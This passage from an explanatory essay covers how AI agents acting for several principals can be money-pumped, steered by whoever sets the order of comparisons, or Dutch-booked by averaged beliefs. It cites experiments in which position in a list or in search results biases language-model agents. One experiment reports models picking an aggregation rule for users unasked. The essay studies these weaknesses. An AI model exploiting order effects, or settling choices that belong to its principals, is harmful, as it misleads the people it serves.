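The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different defence, called *resolute choice*. A resolute agent considers all the outcomes it could reach, adopts a plan that leads to an acceptable one, and sticks to the plan even when it would otherwise prefer to deviate. In the upfront pump, the plan would be to refuse every offer and keep A.

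Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could escape the money pump by following a plan, and rejects them all. If the agent follows its plan while still preferring C at the last step, it acts against its own overall preference, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes by giving up its circular preferences, as defenders of the money-pump argument recommend. If the plan makes deviation impossible, the agent is using an option to bind itself that was missing from the original problem and may have drawbacks of its own. The agent could instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, or about not being the victim of a pump. But Gustafsson says that by the last step those concerns relate to past decisions and sunk costs, and give the agent no reason to turn down something it prefers.

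These replies seem less troubling for someone designing software than for someone defining rationality. A designer can remove an option from a program, and may not mind if the program then sometimes fails to act on its preferences. Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a useful kind of self-control, although he denies that rationality requires it.

The harder problem for an agent with several principals is who makes the commitment. All three prefer keeping A for free to paying for it, so a proposal to refuse every offer beats the pump by three votes to none. But if the principals can amend the proposal, principals 2 and 3 will vote to commit the agent to C instead. Principals 1 and 2 would replace C with B, and principals 1 and 3 would replace B with A, so the commitments form the same circle as the plans. Principals 1 and 3 could also make a private pact to refuse all offers, which would save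 each of them the fee, but at the last vote principal 3 would gain 4 by breaking the pact and taking C.

A commitment therefore protects the agent only if a later majority cannot undo it, for example by changing the assistant's settings. The principals could require unanimity to change the rule, or the designer could fix it before anyone knows which plans are on offer.

Groups that can always vote again may still settle on an option if their members look far enough ahead. Vartiainen (2012), in *One-deviation principle and dynamic voting*, models majorities that can keep replacing the current choice until nobody challenges it. He proves that such a process can have a stable solution, but what the group does may depend on how it arrived at its current choice. For instance, the three principals might stay with A because they all expect that the group would move from C to B and stop there. Principals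 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so they block the move to C, and a trader could not sell C to the group. The same reasoning could keep the group at B or at C if the principals had started there with matching expectations. An assistant that considers only its current booking and the latest offer has no such history to rely on.

### Would a trader know, and what would it prove?

A trader may seem unlikely to know about the circle. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum post, describes looking for a clear case on and off for months without finding one. Levy quotes a similar remark by David Lewis that few swindlers offer sure-loss bets, and that anyone who sees such a swindler coming can refuse to do business.

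The trader in the simple pump needs little knowledge. If the assistant accepts whatever a majority prefers, the trader can offer each of the other two plans in turn and see which one the assistant accepts. With A booked, it refuses B and accepts C. Each swap takes at most two offers, so a full lap takes at most six, and the trader never has to learn who the principals are or how they voted. The upfront pump requires more knowledge, because the trader has to know which later offers will make the threat effective.

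Purchase records can also reveal a circle. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) studies how to measure the money that a trader could extract from a consumer whose purchases are inconsistent. In its worked example, a consumer buys bundle A for 11 when bundle B costs 8, and at other prices buys B for 9 when A costs 7. A trader who bought each bundle at the low price and sold it to the consumer at the high one would pay 15, receive 20 and keep 5. An agent that trades often for its principals would leave similar records, and a company that made many of those trades with it could search them for circles.

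The assistant can lose money even if nobody sets out to swindle it. If separate sellers each offer a plan that a majority prefers to the current one, for an ordinary rebooking fee, the assistant can end up back at its original plan after paying every fee, without any seller knowing about the others. Whether anybody has exploited an AI system in this way is a question for experiments and field evidence.

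Philosophers have mostly used the money pump to try to prove that circular preferences are irrational. This requires the agent to know as much as the trader, because losing to someone with better information is no sign of irrationality. A principal who has lost money will not care much whether the cause was the agent's preferences or the trader's better information, but the difference affects what we can infer from the loss about the agent's preferences.

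Rabinowicz accepts that circular preferences are exploitable but doubts that this makes them irrational, because preferences can be well grounded even if they have bad consequences. He compares them to the beliefs of someone who expects to be brainwashed and therefore distrusts their own future opinions. A bookmaker could profit from the difference between their present and future beliefs, but the distrust is reasonable. The assistant's majority relation is well grounded in a similar sense, since it accurately reflects what most of its principals prefer.

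Levy also attacks a version of the argument that uses no trades. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that someone with circular preferences who faces A, B and C together will prefer another option to whichever one they choose. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not determine preferences among three. A person may prefer C to A when only those two are available and still be content with A when B is also available. The assistant could use majority voting to choose between two plans and another rule to choose among three or more. But this reply doesn't help against a trader who only offers two plans at a time.

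The case for irrationality is weaker still when the circle comes from a group. Some philosophers have defended people with circular preferences by comparing them to the players in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where two people who each choose rationally end up with an outcome that is worse for both than one they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that those players fail because they want different things, whereas one person whose preferences stay the same over time ought to be able to coordinate with themselves. His reply doesn't apply to principals 1, 2 and 3, who do want different things. They lose money because they fail to coordinate, even though each of them has consistent preferences.

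Rabinowicz gives an example of such a failure that involves no voting. A husband and wife own their property jointly, and either can trade it without asking the other. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. A trader lets the wife exchange X for Y, then the husband exchange Y for Z, then the wife exchange Z for X, charging a little each time. Neither spouse has circular preferences, and both may know what is happening. A shared assistant that obeys whichever member of the household spoke last, and pays from a joint account, would be open to the same money pump with only two principals.

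## How can whoever sets the order of comparisons choose the outcome?

A person who controls the agenda, the *setter*, can exploit circular preferences without trading if the assistant permanently drops the loser of each comparison.

With the three holiday plans, whichever one enters last wins, because the only plan that could beat it has already lost.

| First comparison | Winner | Last plan to enter | Booked |
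|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |
| A against B | A | C | C |

Someone who wants plan A to win only has to suggest that the assistant compare B with C first. Nobody has to miscount or misreport anything, and the person who suggests the order takes no money from the group. A tour operator that sells plan A might pay someone to suggest this order, and the principals would see only two fair votes.

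### An order that leaves everybody worse off

Each of the three holiday plans is somebody's favourite. With a fourth option, the agenda can lead to a result that every principal would gladly exchange for another option on the list. Suppose the rankings are:

- Principal 1: x over y over b over a
- Principal 2: a over x over y over b
- Principal 3: b over a over x over y

The setter has the assistant compare x with a, then the winner with b, and then that winner with y.

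| Comparison | Prefer the first option | Prefer the second option | Left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against a | principal 1 | principals 2 and 3 | a |
| a against b | principal 2 | principals 1 and 3 | b |
| b against y | principal 3 | principals 1 and 2 | y |

The assistant books y, although all three principals prefer x to y. It never compares those two, because x dropped out in the first round.

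Four options allow 12 agendas, since it makes no difference which of the first two the setter names first. Option a wins under five of them, b and x under three each, and y under only one. An assistant that picked the order at random would book y only one time in 12. But a setter who wants y can find the right order by working backwards. Since y beats only b, b beats only a, and a beats x, the setter compares a with x first, then brings in b, and then y.

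A designer can prevent this result by having the assistant delete Pareto-dominated options before the comparisons start, which removes y. The setter can still choose among the other three, because x beats b, b beats a, and a beats x. In general, if there are no draws, an option can win under some agenda exactly when a chain of majority wins leads from it to every other option. A Condorcet winner wins under every agenda of this kind because it beats every other option.

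### When the setter can also propose options

A setter who can add proposals has much more power than one who only arranges a fixed list. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), by the political scientist Richard McKelvey, contains the best-known result. In his model, options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal point. McKelvey proved that if every point loses to some other point, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

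Suppose three principals live at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 km from its centre, and each wants their shared assistant to choose a meeting place as close to their own home as possible. The assistant first suggests the centre. Each principal prefers any point inside the circle that is centred on their home and passes through the current suggestion, so a majority prefers any point where two of these circles overlap. Some of these points always lie further from the centre than the current suggestion, and whoever sets the order of comparisons can propose one of them.

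| Meeting place | Principal 1's distance | Principal 2's distance | Principal 3's distance | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2.0 km | 2.0 km | 2.0 km | |
| After vote 1 | 3.7 km | 1.9 km | 1.9 km | 2 and 3 |
| After vote 2 | 3.6 km | 4.9 km | 1.7 km | 1 and 3 |
| After vote 3 | 3.4 km | 4.7 km | 6.6 km | 1 and 2 |

Two of the three principals gain from each move, but after three votes all three have further to travel than at the start.

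McKelvey (1979), *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to continuous preferences that need not depend on distance, provided that no two people's preferences coincide even locally. Under these conditions, McKelvey notes, a setter can generally reach virtually any point, including Pareto-dominated ones. If two of three principals instead agreed about everything, they would win every vote, so the setter could not create a cycle.

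The setter can take almost all of the $900 travel budget through majority votes. Suppose each principal starts with $300 and the setter keeps whatever the principals do not receive. The setter first proposes giving principals 1, 2 and 3 $0, $301 and $301, which principals 2 and 3 accept. Principals 1 and 2 then accept $1, $302 and $0, and principals 1 and 3 accept $2, $0 and $1. After these three votes, the group has $3 and the setter has $897.

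Norman Schofield proved a related theorem in 1978 for smooth preferences. He also gave conditions under which a group can drift along a continuous path whose later points beat earlier ones, so the setter may not need to propose dramatic changes. (Jeffrey Banks later found errors in some of Schofield's proofs and corrected them.)

### What limits the setter

These theorems show what a setter could do, which is far from what happens in most committees. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as the chain requires, and voters must vote for the option they prefer even when they barely care. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that even a setter with all these advantages may not be able to move the outcome far.

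Their measure is the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every *median line*. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If all these lines meet at one point, the yolk has no width and that point is unbeaten. With three principals on a map, this happens only if their homes lie on one straight line. Then any place closer to the middle home beats any place further from it, so the setter can only move the group closer to the middle home.

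Suppose the yolk has radius r and the group starts at distance d from its centre. After k votes, the group can be at most d + 2kr from the centre. For the three homes, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, with a radius of 1 km, so three votes can move the meeting place at most 6 km farther from the centre. Moving inwards is much easier and never takes more than two votes.

Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small relative to the spread of opinion when there are many voters. They point out that some earlier examples of strong agenda control had only three voters. This is less reassuring for a shared assistant, which may well have three principals.

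Procedural rules can also restrict the setter. British and American parliamentary rules normally put the status quo to the vote last, so the setter can replace it only with an option that beats it. Under this rule, the last vote on the meeting place would be between the distant spot and the centre, and all three principals would choose the centre. Similarly, if x were the current booking in the four-option example, the setter could replace it only with a. Another possible rule would limit how far each proposal may depart from the current one. In an example by Feld and colleagues, the yolk has radius 1 and no proposal may move the group more than 6. At a distance of 10 from the centre, this limit cuts the possible outward movement per vote to less than a third.

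In reply to McKelvey, Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) proposed voting on one attribute at a time. The three principals could first vote on how far east to meet and then on how far north. Each vote has a stable result, the median position. But if principal 1 lives due south of the centre, the meeting place is halfway between the other two homes, and principal 1 has to travel 3 km. Turning the axes by 120 degrees would give another principal the long journey. So whoever chooses the attributes still has some control, though less than if they could choose the proposals freely.

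### The flying club and later experiments

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda control on a real group before testing it in the laboratory. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. As Plott and Levine (1978) explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, recalls that one member knew the agenda was meant to obtain that member's favourite fleet. The club chose that fleet, even though the theory behind the agenda was untested and the other members' preferences were largely unknown.

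A questionnaire after the meeting revealed some of the members' preferences. The researchers recreated these in the laboratory by paying each subject an amount that depended on the group's choice, with some changes to make the agenda less likely to succeed. They replaced the aircraft with letters, offered fewer options than the club had faced, and told subjects only their own payments. The agenda had the same mathematical structure as the club's. When the researchers changed the agenda but kept the payments fixed, the groups chose differently.

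Plott and Levine concluded that nobody could dismiss the club's decision as an accident. Plott later said more cautiously that the experiments show agendas influence laboratory groups, but that applying this to the club requires assuming its members had similar preferences and voted on them in the same way as the subjects.

The club's agenda worked differently from those above, because members voted between sets of options. That can give the setter power even without a circle. Suppose an assistant has two coastal plans, K and L, and two inland plans, M and N, which the principals rank as follows:

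- Principal 1: M over K over N over L
- Principal 2: N over K over M over L
- Principal 3: K over M over N over L

K beats each of the other plans, so it would win any series of pairwise comparisons. But if the assistant first asks "coast or inland?" and each principal answers with the location of their favourite plan, inland wins by two to one, which eliminates K. An assistant with a hundred plans to compare would naturally ask such questions.

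Later experiments tested other procedures. Kormendi and Plott's *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (1980) compared committees using simple majority rule with committees using a closed rule, which restricts what members can propose. In all cases the choices came fairly close to the *core*, the options that no group with the power to force a change would want to leave. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* let a chair arrange a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Chairs arranged it to their own advantage, and members did little to punish them. Chairs reduced resentment by returning other members' support more often than ordinary members did.

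### Principals who look ahead

The voters in the pairwise examples are sincere, meaning they vote for whichever of the two options they prefer. In 1969, Robin Farquharson considered voters who also think about where each result will lead. This foresight lets the three principals avoid y.

In the same order as before, x faces a, the winner faces b, and the winner of that vote faces y. In the last vote, a would beat y, but b would lose to y. The vote between a and b is therefore a choice between a and y. Principal 3 prefers b to a but votes for a, because b would lead to y, principal 3's last choice. If x had survived the first vote, it would have gone on to win, so the first vote is a choice between x and a. Principals 2 and 3 choose a, which is the final result.

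No order of pairwise votes can make foresighted principals choose y. Everyone prefers x to y, so anyone who ranks y above a third option must rank x above it too. So x beats y and everything that y beats. Voting theorists say that x *covers* y. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that a setter who announces the whole agenda in advance cannot get foresighted voters to choose anything that the status quo covers. (Nicholas Miller had studied the uncovered options in 1980, and Banks identified the exact set of possible outcomes in 1985.) Feld and colleagues calculate that the result can then lie at most 4r further from the centre of the map than the starting point, however many proposals the agenda contains.

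Foresight does not protect the principals in the original three-plan circle. If A enters last, they can see that A would beat B but lose to C. The vote between B and C is therefore a choice between A and C, which C wins. A setter who wants C to win only has to put A last instead of C. Under some procedures, foresight can still lead to Pareto-dominated results, as in Xia, Conitzer and Lang's series of yes-or-no issues.

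Voters can look ahead only if they also know the full agenda and which options beat which. If the setter introduces proposals one at a time, voters have little choice but to vote sincerely.

Principals who only give an assistant their rankings cannot adjust their votes between comparisons. Unless they report a false ranking, the assistant votes sincerely for them every time. It has everybody's rankings, so it could look ahead on their behalf, but only if it knows which plans are still to come. If it knows all the plans, it can examine all the pairwise results together and does not need an agenda. The agenda setter's power is therefore hardest to remove when plans arrive one by one, as offers from sellers often do.

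### Who sets an AI agent's agenda

The operator, the business that builds a product on the model, has the most obvious opportunity to set the order. It can decide which plans the assistant retrieves first, which filter questions the assistant asks and whether the current booking enters first or last. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that designers cannot avoid such decisions, because someone has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them before the group has any combined values. Baum warns that designers may make these choices in their own interest, and compares manipulating how values are combined to gerrymandering.

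A user can set the agenda by speaking first. In the holiday example, a user who wants plan A can get it by opening with "B or C?" An order of authority like the one in Yang and colleagues' model does not help when the users are equals. If the assistant rebooks whenever a majority prefers a new suggestion, a user can also wait until the group holds a plan that their favourite beats, then suggest it.

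Sellers can influence the order by timing their offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought from other agents. The buyers accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Being first gave a proposal 10 to 30 times as much advantage as being better. The first proposal had the advantage because these buyers often stopped before comparing anything, whereas in a majority circle the last option has it.

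Newer models are still sensitive to order when they have to search for information. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions with one right and one wrong candidate answer. The first page of search results contained a document supporting each answer, and the researchers switched their order. Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models, including 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, the researchers detected an order effect in only one model. The two conditions also differed in effort, since the searching agents had only three tool calls. But Opus 5's results suggest that its errors were largely due to stopping early. When the misleading document came first, it gave the wrong answer in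 none of the 58 trials where it opened the other document, and in 43 per cent of the 142 trials where it didn't.

Order also has a strong effect when little else distinguishes the options. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), OpenAI and DeepSeek models picked the first of two neutrally described tools in 80 to 97 per cent of trials, while Claude picked it in only 21 per cent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that order influenced 13 of 17 models when products were closely matched, usually in favor of the one they viewed second. To exploit order, a seller would therefore need to know which model the buyer uses. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that in longer lists, order mostly affects the choice among the few options a model already ranks highest.

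*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the value of being listed first by raising the price of one of two matched products. For models that responded strongly to price, being listed first made up for a price difference of at most 3.2 per cent. The figure was 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and over 80 per cent for two models whose choices depended little on price. The platform controls this advantage and could presumably sell it. Telling shopping agents to ignore position is a weak defence, since it did not remove the effect in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025).

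All these experiments gave the agent a single task or customer, so the order effects came from the models, not from a majority circle. A program that counts votes correctly would not show these effects. But if a language model makes the comparisons for a group, whoever sets the order could exploit both the model's sensitivity to order and the circle in the principals' preferences.

A language model that judges pairs can have circular preferences of its own. Developers often rank AI systems by having such a judge compare each one with a fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the resulting ranking depends heavily on the baseline. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whoever picks the baseline can choose the winner. C comes first when A is the baseline, A when B is, and B when C is.

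The agent may also choose the procedure itself. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two users' ratings of five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied user. For example, one option might be rated 10 and 3 while another is rated 6 and 6. When the prompt did not say who should choose between these two criteria, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the users kept that choice for themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked. When the users left it to the model, all three models always made a recommendation, but they differed in how often they favored the higher total, so the choice of model could change the result.

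## Can combining the principals' beliefs also expose the agent to sure losses?

The principals in the earlier examples disagreed about what they wanted. They may also disagree about facts, such as whether a hotel has broken its contract or how likely a strike is. An agent that acts for all of them then has to combine their beliefs, and the combination can be inconsistent even when each principal's beliefs are consistent.

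### Majorities that contradict themselves

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
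| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*. The defendant goes free if the court votes on liability, but is liable if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from those votes. In List and Pettit's other example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss is bearable, yet all three oppose the sacrifice because each rejects one of the premises. An assistant that polled them only on the premises would give up the pay rise even though all three wanted to keep it.

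The Condorcet cycle has the same structure as the judges' votes. The premises are "A is above B" and "B is above C", and the conclusion is "A is above C". Principal 1 accepts all three statements, while principals 2 and 3 each accept one premise and reject the conclusion.

List and Pettit also prove a counterpart to Arrow's theorem. They want the group's judgements to be complete (for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). If the propositions include P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q", no rule can guarantee this and also meet three conditions:

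- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of individual judgements that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The court's votes are enough to prove the theorem for three members. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" each have two supporters, so under anonymity and systematicity the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because completeness then commits the court to "no contract", "no breach" and "liable".

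A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It can vote only on the premises, which violates systematicity, or let one member decide, which violates anonymity. Majority voting also works if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The group then adopts the judgements of the person in the middle.

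### The order of the questions

An agent often settles questions one at a time and treats its earlier answers as fixed. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, a working paper with a journal version published in 2004) shows that the order of the questions can then determine the answers. A three-member government must decide whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. Each member supports a different pair of spending increases, and nobody wants higher taxes. All three agree that the government can afford two increases without raising taxes, but not three.

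If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise, approves more money for education and health care, and then has to reject more money for defence, even though two of the three members support it. If it votes on taxes last, it approves all three spending increases and is committed to a tax rise that every member opposes. For the same reason, an assistant that books a trip piece by piece could exceed a budget that all its principals wanted to keep.

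List proves that the order of the questions can determine whether a group accepts a proposition or its negation exactly when the group's initial judgements contradict each other about it. In that case, one consistent set of those judgements implies the proposition and another implies its negation, so whoever chooses the questions can get either result by choosing which set comes first. He also shows that if a method of combining votes proposition by proposition treats members alike, and the process always reaches a decision on every proposition, the method cannot prevent this dependence on order for every possible set of views.

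### A sure loss from averaging

If the agent averages its principals' probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no votes, it avoids contradictions like the court's, because the average always obeys the laws of probability. But problems arise when the agent learns something new.

Suppose two business partners, principals 1 and 2, share an AI agent that trades from their joint account. They disagree about whether there will be a rail strike next month (E) and whether a strike would last more than a week (H).

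| | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| H given E | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| E and H | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Under the averaged probabilities, the chance of H given E is 0.37 / 0.5 = 0.74. Now suppose the strike begins. Principal 1 assigns probability 0.9 to a long strike and principal 2 assigns 0.1, so an agent that averages their current opinions assigns 0.5. A trader can profit from the difference between 0.74 and 0.5.

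| Trade | If there is a strike | If there is no strike |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays $74 for a bet that returns $100 if the strike is long, with a refund if there is no strike | −$74 | $0 |
| Agent sells that bet back for $50 when the strike begins | +$50 | |
| Agent pays $12 for a bet that returns $24 if there is a strike | +$12 | −$12 |
| Total | −$12 | −$12 |

Every price is fair by the agent's own probabilities at the time, and the trader could add a cent to each offer to make it attractive. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The trader has to know the partners' opinions and the averaging rule, but not whether there will be a strike. Neither partner acting alone would accept all these trades, because each would value the bet on a long strike the same before and after the strike began.

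The 0.74 is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities that the partners gave to the strike. When the agent averages again after the strike begins, it resets both weights to one half and so ignores the fact that principal 1 predicted the strike better. It could instead average once and then update that average as evidence comes in. It would then still value the bet at $74 after the strike began, and would refuse to sell it for $50. But its probabilities would depend on when it averaged. If the partners had first hired it the day after the strike began, it would have assigned a probability of 0.5 on the same evidence.

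### Geometric pooling and its price

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, describe a Dutch book that begins with a bet every member of the group likes. A company's board is split evenly over two possible investments, an anvil factory and a balloon factory. One half gives the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3, and the other half reverses these numbers. Everyone treats the two results as independent. A broker offers the board a $20,000 bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves put the chance of this at 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,560, so the board accepts. A year later, when everyone knows whether the anvil factory succeeded, the broker charges $18,000 for a second bet that pays $37,000 if the first one loses. The board's average probability for that is now 1/2, which makes the second bet worth $18,500,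 so the board accepts again. It has paid $38,000 in total and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds.

*Geometric pooling* prevents this. For each complete description of how things might turn out, the agent multiplies the principals' probabilities and takes the nth root, where n is the number of principals. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Possibility | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Root of the product | Rescaled |
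|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strike | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.1875 |
| Short strike | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.1875 |
| No strike | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.625 |

A long strike and a short one are now equally likely, so the probability of H given E is 0.5 both before and after the strike begins, and the trader has no difference to exploit. The method works because learning E divides all of principal 1's remaining probabilities by 0.8 and all of principal 2's by 0.2. These factors change the product for every remaining possibility by the same proportion, so rescaling cancels them.

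One drawback is that the agent sometimes overrules a unanimous opinion. Under geometric pooling, the company's board gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. It therefore values the opening bet at $18,500 and refuses it, though every member wants to accept. Russell and colleagues prove that, for a group of two, no rule can treat the members alike, give the same result whether it pools beliefs before or after learning new information, and always keep a probability that everyone agrees on. The same holds for larger groups if the rule must also treat all possibilities alike.

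Geometric pooling also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. In the table, the probability of a strike is 0.375. If the agent had considered only "strike" and "no strike", the same method would have given 0.5. A designer therefore has to fix the list of possibilities in advance. Otherwise a trader could sell the agent a $100 bet on a strike for $50, bring up the question of how long the strike might last, and buy the bet back for $37.50. Finally, any principal can rule out a possibility by giving it a probability of zero, because that makes the whole product zero.

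### Combining beliefs and utilities

Both partners wanted a larger bank balance. If principals differ in aims as well as beliefs, averaging can fail in a single choice, before anyone learns anything. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of Jasper and Kamal, who are thinking of seeing a film called *Ocean*. They don't know whether it is a nature documentary or a heist film. Staying at home is worth 0 to both.

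| | Chance of documentary | Value if documentary | Value if heist film | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper | 3/4 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Kamal | 1/4 | −5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both want to go, but an agent that averages their beliefs and their values will keep them at home. If it had ignored what kind of film it was and averaged the value each placed on going, it would have sent them to the cinema. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a result by Matthias Hild that such group preferences can flip back and forth many times as a choice is described in more detail. So whoever decides how much detail the agent considers can influence what it does, much as an agenda setter can.

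The problem remains under other ways of combining beliefs and values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assume that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If the method also preserves unanimous beliefs and never chooses a Pareto-dominated option, the group's beliefs must always be those of one member. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asks when a group can maximise expected utility, as its members do, and still respect their unanimous preferences. Only dictatorship satisfies weak versions of that requirement. A stronger version, under which the group must also adopt any member's preference when nobody else objects, can be met only if the members share the same beliefs or the same utilities. Both results depend on technical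 assumptions about how much the members' beliefs and utilities vary, and have exceptions without them.

An agent might reasonably ignore some unanimous preferences. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, discusses two gentlemen who want to duel because each is confident of winning. Their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs, so it is a poor reason for a shared agent to arrange the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed that if the group must respect unanimity only where the principals agree on the relevant probabilities, it can average both beliefs and utilities. But an agent with averaged beliefs is still vulnerable to the strike bets. Dietrich requires the group to respect unanimity only when the principals agree on every probability. The group must also update correctly on new information and respond smoothly to small changes in the principals' preferences. With at least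 three possible states of the world, the only rules that meet these requirements combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by geometric pooling.

### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the unanimity requirement but does not separate beliefs from values. He considers two principals who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They must choose a policy, meaning a plan for how a machine will respond to everything it might observe. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both principals, each judging by their own beliefs.

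Critch proves that every such policy starts with a weight for each principal and then follows one formula. At each step it chooses the action with the highest total of

initial weight × probability the principal gave to the observations so far × the principal's own expected utility

The probabilities are conditional on the machine's past actions, so the weights shift towards whichever principal better predicted what the machine would observe. If the principals have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in a theorem by John Harsanyi.

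In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each expects 20. If it gives Alice everything when it sees red and Bob everything when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

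No fixed weights produce this better policy. The robot always gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, always gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, and always halves it if her weight is in between. Under Critch's formula, equal initial weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob when the robot sees red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for halving it and 3 for giving it to Bob.

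A robot with one fixed utility function over who gets the cake would ignore the colour, which affects neither the cake nor how much anyone enjoys it. Critch's robot, however, cares more about Alice after seeing red. It behaves like a single expected-utility maximiser only if we imagine it as uncertain between two packages, one in which Alice's beliefs are true and her utility matters, and one in which Bob's beliefs are true and his utility matters. Critch calls this a mathematically useful fiction. It shows that the robot never has a reason to abandon its original plan.

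### Can a trader exploit the shifting weights?

The strike bets do not cause a sure loss for an agent that follows Critch's policy. The agent could refuse every trade, and both partners prefer that to a certain loss of $12, so a policy that accepts all three trades is not Pareto optimal. If the partners start with equal weights, the agent changes them to 0.8 and 0.2 after the strike begins. It still values the bet on a long strike at $74 and refuses to sell it for $50.

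But if the principals keep their money separate, a trader can still make a certain profit. Suppose Alice and Bob value money in proportion to its amount, and a trader offers to collect $8 from whoever guesses the colour wrong and pay $1 to the other. Alice expects to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $8 = $0.10, and so does Bob. The agent accepts if its only alternative is no bet, and Alice and Bob together lose $7 to the trader whatever the colour. An agent that could arrange the bet itself would have the loser pay the full $8 to the winner, without the trader.

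For the policy to work, the agent must also keep to it when the losing principal objects. If principal 1 assigns probability 0.8 to each of ten independent events, principal 2 assigns 0.2, and all ten happen, principal 1 ends up with over a million times the weight of principal 2. Both accepted this risk at the start because each expected to be the better forecaster, but principal 2 now has a strong reason to demand equal weights again. If the agent agrees and resets the weights after each observation, it is averaging afresh again, and the trader can repeat the strike bets.

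Critch's theorem does not determine what the initial weights should be, and even a policy that serves only one principal can be Pareto optimal. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each principal actually believes. Critch notes that principals may have reason to misreport their beliefs. They might also tamper with what the agent observes. For example, Alice would get the whole cake if she could secretly tint the robot's camera red.

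## How often do cycles arise, and have AI systems been exploited through them?

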